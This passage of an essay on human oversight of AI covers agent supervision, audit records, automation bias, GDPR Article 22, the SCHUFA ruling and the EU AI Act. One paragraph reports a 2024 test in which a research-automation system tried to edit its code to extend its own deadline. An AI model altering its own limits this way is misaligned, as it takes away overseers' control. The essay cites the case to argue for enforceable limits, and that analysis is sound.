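This is weak evidence about live supervision, because the team did not watch the agents continuously, but it shows that one well-chosen signal can be easier to use than a full log. In the welfare office, a similar signal could be the share of two-adult households that the software classifies as couples. A sudden jump would be a reason to investigate, but the software could still misclassify many flatmates even if the share stayed steady.

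Steering includes setting limits and giving instructions before an agent starts. The laboratory's researchers disagreed about how detailed the instructions should be. Short instructions left the agent to make its own assumptions, and in a small experiment it did slightly worse when the instructions were short. Long instructions might supply so much of the method that success would be weak evidence of the agent's ability. They also cost more to run and required the researchers to foresee problems.

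A written limit is also of little use if the agent can change it. Passi and Singh cite a 2024 test by the company Sakana AI in which a system for automating research ran out of time and tried to edit the code to extend its deadline. The office should enforce important limits where the agent can't alter them, for example by giving it no access to the program that sends letters.

Mitchell and colleagues also argue that people need to supervise agents during a task, because reviewers miss errors when they check outputs and nobody can test every possible sequence of actions beforehand. Passi co-wrote that paper too, so it isn't independent support. The laboratory examples show how each practice can miss an error, but Passi and Singh did not measure which practice catches the most errors.

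### Someone who can stop it, and a record of why

Passi and Singh recommend that organisations decide in advance who can halt an agent, revoke its access, make it repeat a task or contest a result before anyone relies on it. That person also needs time, training and access to the records. These measures let the person act on problems rather than just be named on a form.

In the welfare office, the caseworker shouldn't be the only person responsible for oversight. She can stop one refusal, but someone else must be able to suspend every refusal that depends on the software's classification of couples. Gaube and colleagues distinguish three kinds of oversight. Real-time oversight checks single outputs, systemic oversight looks for patterns and changes the system, and compliance oversight enforces rules and contracts. An office could name someone for each kind, as long as problems reported to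 one of them reach the others.

The people doing this work want clear roles too. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) asked experts to check an AI system's grading of 82 student answers in 20 minutes, or about 15 seconds per answer. Participants often tried to check them all, which they found ineffective and frustrating. Afterwards, they asked for a clear understanding of their tasks and responsibilities, among other things. The workshops collected participants' views on what they needed and did not test whether clear roles helped them catch more errors.

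A useful record would show which version of the software ran, which documents it read, what the caseworker saw and changed, and why. It should also show who set the refusal rules and the time allowed per file. Otherwise, an investigator will find the caseworker's name but not the manager's decisions, and the caseworker is more likely to become another moral crumple zone, blamed for failures they had little control over.

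In *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, Caputo (2026) proposes a similar record for American government agencies, which had reported 3,611 uses of AI, 445 of them "high-impact". Each system would have a dossier on its purpose, testing, monitoring and versions. An important change to the software could count as a change to the rule it applies, which would require a new legal process. Courts would give more weight to an agency's decision if the agency had audited its AI properly. The proposal would give agencies a reason to keep good records, but it is not evidence that the records would improve decisions.

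The office can also use records to audit overrides. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, point out that a single decision rarely proves automation bias, so investigators usually need to examine many. Suppose caseworkers override 5% of recommendations on average, but one caseworker overrides the recommendation in only 1 of her 400 files instead of the expected 20. If the office assigns files at random, chance is very unlikely to explain the difference. The office could then check how long she spends on each file and whether she opens the documents.

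An agency needs to recheck a sample of the cases where a caseworker agreed with the software, since she may have been right to agree. It should also compare decisions about claimants of different backgrounds to look for selective adherence. But it should not set a target for overrides, because caseworkers could meet it by rejecting the software's recommendations at random.

### What European law requires

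Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. It allows exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and decisions authorised by law, with safeguards for the person affected. A 2023 ruling made it harder for organisations to avoid Article 22 by having an employee approve each decision.

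One case before the Court of Justice of the European Union concerned SCHUFA, a German company that calculates how likely people are to repay their debts. A lender had refused someone a loan after receiving a poor SCHUFA score, and SCHUFA argued that the lender had made the decision. The court ruled that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. If only the lender's refusal counted as the decision, SCHUFA could avoid the rules for automated decisions, while the lender might be unable to explain the score.

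Laux and Ruschemeier read the ruling as covering cases in which an employee has real power to decide but the software's result is decisive. A welfare claimant could therefore argue that the software made the decision even though a caseworker approved it. It remains unclear how much human involvement is enough, and an outsider would find it very hard to prove who really decided.

The EU's AI Act adds duties for systems it classes as high-risk, including many used to administer public benefits. Under Article 14, the *provider*, who develops the system or has it developed, must design it so that people can oversee it effectively, which includes understanding its limits and being able to override or stop it. Under Article 26, the *deployer*, who uses the system, must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

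These duties don't yet apply. An amending law postponed the high-risk rules, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). They will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses listed in the Act, such as benefits and hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

Article 14 also requires providers to enable overseers to "remain aware" of automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier object that providers control only some causes of this bias, such as the interface and the instructions, while deployers control others, including workload, training and the working environment. The vendor of the welfare software can put a warning on the screen, but it can't give the caseworker more than forty seconds per file. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that deployers should share the duty, since Article 26 already requires them to provide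 training and support, but the Act doesn't explicitly make it a shared duty.

Awareness of automation bias may not be enough either. The doctors in Qazi and colleagues' trial had learned to evaluate AI output critically, and those given flawed advice still scored lower. A provider that only has to warn overseers could meet its duty without making them better at catching errors. Laux and Ruschemeier therefore read Article 14 as requiring measures that reduce the bias. They suggest that the technical standards for the Act should refer to current research. They also suggest that testing each oversight arrangement experimentally might be the best safeguard, though they expect lawmakers to find this too expensive to require for every system.

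It can also be hard to agree on what counts as an error. In one example, a vendor considers hiring software fair if women's selection rate is at least 80% of men's. If the software invites three of ten women and four of ten men, the ratio is only 75%. But inviting one more woman would make the rates equal, so an overseer may reasonably doubt that the gap shows discrimination. She also has to apply anti-discrimination law, which doesn't simply adopt the vendor's threshold.

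Pressure to prevent automation bias could make overseers reject too much good advice. The Act names this bias but not the opposite one, so providers may have an incentive to encourage overrides. The additional mistakes would then harm the deployer and the people affected. Even an office that complied with Articles 14 and 26 could be making automated decisions under Article 22, because under the SCHUFA ruling this depends on how much the software's result determines the outcome.

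### Justifying the system first

Green thinks that rules requiring human oversight can do harm even when organisations follow them. If people can't reliably correct an algorithm, requiring them to oversee it gives a false sense of security and makes a flawed system look acceptable. It also shifts responsibility from the officials who chose the system to the employees who use it. The welfare office, for example, could answer criticism of its software by pointing out that a caseworker makes the final decision.

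He proposes that an agency should first have to justify using an algorithm for the decision at all and provide evidence that the planned human oversight works. The public could then review this case, and the agency could use the system only after a democratic process had approved it. This puts the burden of proof on the people who want the system, before any claimant is wrongly refused.

The legal scholars Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price describe a related mistake in *Humans in the Loop* (2023). Lawmakers see that machines lack some human abilities and assume that adding a person will supply them. But people and machines influence each other, so the combination can have problems that neither has alone. The scholars want lawmakers to decide what the person is there to do and regulate the person and machine as one system. For example, someone there to correct errors needs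 time and evidence, while someone there to treat claimants with dignity needs to be able to listen to them.

The welfare office could test its arrangement before using it on real claimants. It could have caseworkers review the software's decisions on 1,000 old claims with known answers, at the pace the job would require. If the decisions contain more errors after review than before, requiring the caseworkers' approval would not protect anyone. The office should also have other caseworkers decide the same claims without the software, because the best choice might be not to buy it.

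Green's argument is weaker against human review that has passed such a test. The hotline workers in Allegheny County corrected some of their tool's errors. People can also respond to circumstances that nobody foresaw when designing or testing the system. An institution may justify its software by its average results and still get an unusual case wrong. The claimant with the landlord's letter then needs someone who will read the letter and has the power to grant her claim.
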